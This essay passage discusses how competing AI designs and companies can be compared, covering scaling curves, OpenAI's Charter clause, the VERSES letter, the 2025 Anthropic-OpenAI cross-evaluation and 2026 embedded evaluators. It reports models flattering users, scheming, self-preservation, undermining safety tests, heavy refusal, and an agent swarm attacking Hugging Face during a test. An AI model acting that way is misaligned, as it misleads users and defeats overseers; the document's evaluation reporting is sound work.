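The obvious way to settle the dispute is to train both kinds of system with the same computing power and compare them. Researchers usually start with small versions because they are cheap to train, but the results can be misleading.

Here is an invented example. Let *C* be the amount of computing power, where 1 is a small training run, and suppose that two designs have these losses (lower is better):

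Design A: 4*C*^−0.05  
Design B: 5*C*^−0.07

| *C* | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| 70,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

B starts 25% worse but improves faster. The curves cross where *C*^0.02 = 5/4, so *C* is 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000. A laboratory that stopped at *C* = 10,000 would have found A better in every test it ran.

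A careful laboratory would notice that B was catching up and try to predict where the curves would cross, but the prediction is very sensitive to small errors. The curves would cross at about 7,500 if B's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.07, and at about 2.9 million if it were 0.065. The laboratory would also have to assume that both trends continue, which it could check only by doing the larger runs.

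If a small run costs $100, a university group with $100,000 can afford one run at *C* = 1,000, where B is still 9% worse. A run at the crossing costs $7 million, and one at *C* = 1,000,000 costs $100 million. AMI could easily pay for the first and, with some difficulty, the second. A large language model company could pay for either. Under the evaluation rule, even a 1% chance of a finding worth $1 billion would justify spending $7 million.

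Staffing and incentives are therefore bigger obstacles for the companies than money. To test a rival design fairly, a language model company would have to take good engineers off its own models and give them enough time to make the rival work. AMI has the right engineers but little reason to publish a test that its own design lost. A government could pay both sides and appoint a moderator, as the US Air Force did for cognitive architectures, but this would cost much more than the Air Force project did.

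The example also assumes that both designs have the same kind of loss, but a language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, while a JEPA's measures how well it predicts its own summaries. If a JEPA halved every number in its summaries, its squared error would fall to a quarter even though the model had learned nothing more about the video. The two sides would have to agree on a task instead, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. A language model company might prefer office work, in which case they would again disagree about the test.

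### Improvements that did not transfer

Researchers have already made this kind of comparison for smaller changes. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested many published changes to the Transformer in one shared setting. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that did were either minor or developed in the same codebase the team used for its tests. The team suspected that the original gains depended heavily on details of the software.

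They mostly kept the same training settings for every version, which may have put some of the changes at a disadvantage. But later practice supports part of their result. Two small changes that did well in their tests, a different activation function and a simpler way of keeping signals within a suitable range, became common in language models from other companies, including Meta's Llama. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues, including Narang, compared ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one could change with size, which is the problem that the invented crossing curves illustrate.

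A design may also lose because it does not suit the available computers. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks are her main example. Most of the important ideas behind them were decades old by the 2010s, when researchers started running the networks on graphics processors, chips made for video games. In 2012 one experiment used 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, another group did similar work with two such cores and four graphics processors.

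Researchers can sometimes improve a design's chances by writing software that helps it run well on existing hardware. Albert Gu and Tri Dao developed Mamba (2023) as an alternative to the Transformer. Standard software would have run one of its steps slowly, so they wrote a version suited to the memory of graphics processors. Mamba then competed well with Transformers of the same size, at least up to a few billion parameters.

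Hooker's argument applies more to Oak Lab than to AMI. Sutton and Javed want their agent to learn without storing or replaying data, but graphics processors work best on many examples at once. If their agent lost to a language model on those chips, the loss might be due more to the chips than to the idea. AMI would have less reason to blame the hardware, because LeCun's proposal can use Transformers and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has invested in AMI. But any losing team can blame the hardware lottery, so a team that does should have to say which computer would reverse the result and why.

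### Money and considered disagreement

Each side has strong financial reasons to discount the other. AP reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff would lose a lot if language models turned out to be a dead end. AMI's investors have put in a billion dollars, expecting that something else will be needed. Each company has also hired people whose skills are worth most if its own approach succeeds.

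None of this shows that either side is wrong, just as competing with Rosenblatt for funding did not make Minsky and Papert's theorems false. LeCun published his objections in 2022, when he was a senior employee of Meta and more than three years before AMI raised any money. AMI therefore cannot have caused his opinion, although it gives him a reason not to change it. Sutton has worked on learning from experience for decades, and told Patel that he was content to be out of step with his field for a long time because he had occasionally been proved right. That explains his persistence, but people who were never proved right can be just as persistent, so it is not evidence for his present view.

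The investment is weak evidence too. An investor who thought AMI had a 95% chance of failing could still accept a valuation of $3.5 billion if success would make the company worth $70 billion. The same reasoning applies to investors in language models, who may also expect large profits from systems that never become generally intelligent.

AMI's position seems to have softened since LeCun founded the company. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* describes a move from directly opposing language models to presenting world models as a complementary route. AMI may have changed its view, or it may be avoiding a quarrel with potential customers who already use language models. LeCun still called language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter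 of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A researcher who accepts that estimate could still reasonably choose to work on either language models or the parts of intelligence they lack.

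## Frontier companies testing each other's models

LeCun and Sutton started building something other than language models. OpenAI and Anthropic both build language models, so their researchers could understand one another's work far more easily than Goertzel and Yudkowsky could understand each other's. But the companies sell competing products, and each would lose money if the other copied its methods, so their commercial interests affect what they let each other see more than their theories do.

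### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

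To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to evaluate a rival's values, its attention to safety and its chance of success. The Charter does not name anyone to estimate that chance. Suppose a rival puts it at 60%, while OpenAI, which has seen only the rival's published work, puts it at 20%. The rival could try to persuade OpenAI by showing it its best unpublished research. If that failed, the rival would have given its secrets to a competitor and received nothing in return.

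OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The clause's present status is unclear. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, because its new principles left the promise out, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This is almost the opposite of the 2018 plan, which would have concentrated effort on a single leading project.

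### The letter from VERSES

One company, VERSES, tried to use the clause in *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, which appeared in the *New York Times* on 19 December 2023. Gabriel René, the company's chief executive, began with Altman's remark a few weeks earlier that language models would not lead to AGI without "another breakthrough", and said that VERSES had just made one.

VERSES works on active inference, an approach led by its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference agent keeps a model of what causes its sensations, and chooses actions that should produce the sensations it prefers or reduce its uncertainty. For example, a robot that does not know which of two doors leads to its charger might look for a sign before trying either. The calculations grow very quickly, since 20 yes-or-no facts have about a million possible combinations and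 40 have about a trillion. René said that the company believed it had solved this problem, and that its agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning systems with far less data.

VERSES gave no test results in the letter to support these claims, and admitted that it was "still in the early stages". It quoted the promise in OpenAI's Charter but left out the Charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and never claimed to meet it. On this evidence, VERSES did not qualify for OpenAI's help.

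René also asked OpenAI to evaluate VERSES's work, goals and timelines, which was a more reasonable request. OpenAI does not seem to have answered in public. A short meeting would have taken little time, but the letter gave OpenAI no reason to expect more from VERSES than from anyone else who claimed a breakthrough. VERSES could have given it one by releasing something for outsiders to test, as Sapient later did with HRM. The letter may still have been useful to VERSES. Its shares were publicly traded, and VERSES (2023) issued a press release about the letter on the same day.

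### Anthropic and OpenAI exchange tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own.

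| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and undermining safety tests | Conflicting instructions, attempts to get round safeguards, invented facts, and scheming |
| Strongest result | o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude was very good at putting a developer's instructions before a user's |
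| Weakest result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests | Claude resisted attempts to get round its safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini |

Neither company gave the other much special access. Each tested the other's public models through an API, the interface that lets customers' programs send requests to a model. But each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models, because a filter that blocks a dangerous request prevents the tester from seeing how the model would have responded.

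In Anthropic's largest test, an agent based on Claude invented a situation, played the part of a user and talked to the model being tested for many turns. Another copy of Claude graded the conversation, usually without being told which model had taken part. The results for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude grader might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, but any such bias did not hide o3's good results.

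Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all of them sometimes behaved worryingly in simulated situations. Every model except o3 was somewhat prone to flattery, which included occasionally agreeing with users who seemed delusional.

OpenAI's tests for invented facts show why it is difficult to compare models from different companies. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made more things up.

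| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs half a point | Score if it costs a full point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Bold model | 10 | 40 | 50 | 15 | −10 |

The bold model does better in the first scoring column and the cautious one in the second. A company making a brainstorming tool could reasonably choose differently from one making a tool for lawyers.

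Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against exact comparisons between their models, because each knew its own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic had to leave out o3-pro, which did not work with its usual tools, and could not run tests that needed access to a model's private reasoning. It also said that its scores depended heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting instructions. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had found by trying to mislead OpenAI's own models. Claude did well on these prompts, but it may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

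The exercise improved both companies' tests, but neither reported a change in the direction of its research. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities, and that GPT-5, released before the reports came out, was already better in several of these areas. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues said that close coordination "demands substantial logistical investment" and would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work. They preferred to publish their tests for everyone to use.

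### What a model's behaviour leaves out

These tests could show that o3 was more cautious than GPT-4.1, but not why. Two companies' models might both refuse 95% of dangerous requests, even though one company used a general method that worked the first time, while the other tried forty methods that failed and then trained its model on thousands of requests very similar to the ones in the test. A researcher deciding which company to join, or which method to copy, would want to know this but couldn't learn it from the scores.

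A company's history of failed attempts is particularly valuable to a rival, which can use it to avoid repeating them. Testing a finished model cannot reveal that history or what the company plans to do next. By the time outsiders can use a model, its developers have usually moved on to other work. GPT-5, for example, came out in the few weeks between the tests and the reports.

Judging a company's safety requires more than testing how its model behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Its main example is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo says that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this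 because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and benefits if companies pay for more thorough evaluations, but the argument is sound, because an evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot check whether anyone was monitoring the agents.

### Why they do not show each other more

Trade secrets are the best-documented obstacle. In October 2026, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, described talks between the two companies and outside evaluators. According to people familiar with the talks, the companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to work inside two companies at the same time. If companies are this cautious about independent evaluators, they are unlikely to let a competitor's researchers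 test their models.

Some secrets are also evidence about risk. A new training method may be both commercially valuable and the reason a model behaves badly, so a company that removes the method from a report also removes the explanation for the behaviour.

Companies have also published less about their most advanced systems. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. Bowman and colleagues said that a significant part of the work on alignment tests also takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. These examples don't show how much publication has fallen overall, and both companies still publish a lot. But an outsider who wanted to rebuild one of their leading models, as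 Cooper and colleagues rebuilt Soar, would have no adequate description to start from.

There is much less evidence that competition law is an obstacle. It generally forbids agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and regulators can be suspicious of rivals who exchange detailed plans. OpenAI's promise to stop competing might have raised this problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that some forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support, but he was discussing limits on the pace of development. Competition law did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's public models, though it is less clear that it would allow them to exchange research plans.

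Security is a stronger reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious people, and each extra person with access is another possible source of a leak. If ten rivals each sent six researchers to examine a company, and each researcher had a 0.1% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 6%.

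Staff time matters less for companies of this size. Apollo's current work at OpenAI involves six people for four months, which would be a small commitment for a large laboratory. Employees of the company being tested also have to answer questions and prepare documents, which may explain why Anthropic found even the limited 2025 exercise demanding.

Companies do share warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members later agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. They have a common interest in doing so because a disaster caused by a weakness in one model could damage the whole industry. They have no such interest in sharing ideas that could put a rival ahead.

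### Evaluators with desks and passes

After the attack on Hugging Face, companies began to give outsiders more access. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Altman replied that it was a great idea and "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

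The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

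On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

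| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on other terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | For METR, roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI and the evaluator agree that a particular study needs, which can include unfinished models, source code and training data |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | For Apollo, mostly people whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
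| Publication | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information | Evaluators publish reports, and OpenAI can remove confidential information |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so it is as much a collaborator as an evaluator.

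OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow tasks and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that they did not have the access an employee would. They still have much more access than Anthropic had in 2025, when it could only send requests to finished models.

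Evaluators also have some protection if a company restricts them too much, because they can alert readers that something important may be missing. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR can complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report, but it can't reveal what was removed.

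### Safety practices or research plans?

Both companies give the evaluators some access to training, as well as to models and safeguards. The evaluators will probably also learn something about research plans, particularly at Anthropic, where METR's team works alongside employees. But their task is to assess risk, and neither company has asked them whether its own approach is likely to lead to AGI or whether a competitor's would work better.

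The restrictions also protect the information that would help most with such a judgement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic normally withholds details of its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, but that it may share these details when the stakes justify it. METR is now inside both companies, but Anthropic requires METR's team to keep its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it unlikely that anyone will see both companies' research and say which is more promising.

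In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. A law could extend embedded evaluation to companies that would not volunteer for it and settle what evaluators are entitled to see.

Such evaluators could supply part of what OpenAI's 2018 promise lacked by telling OpenAI whether a rival was safety-conscious without revealing the rival's secrets. To judge whether the rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, they would also need to study its research plans, and the rival would have to let them share their conclusion with OpenAI.
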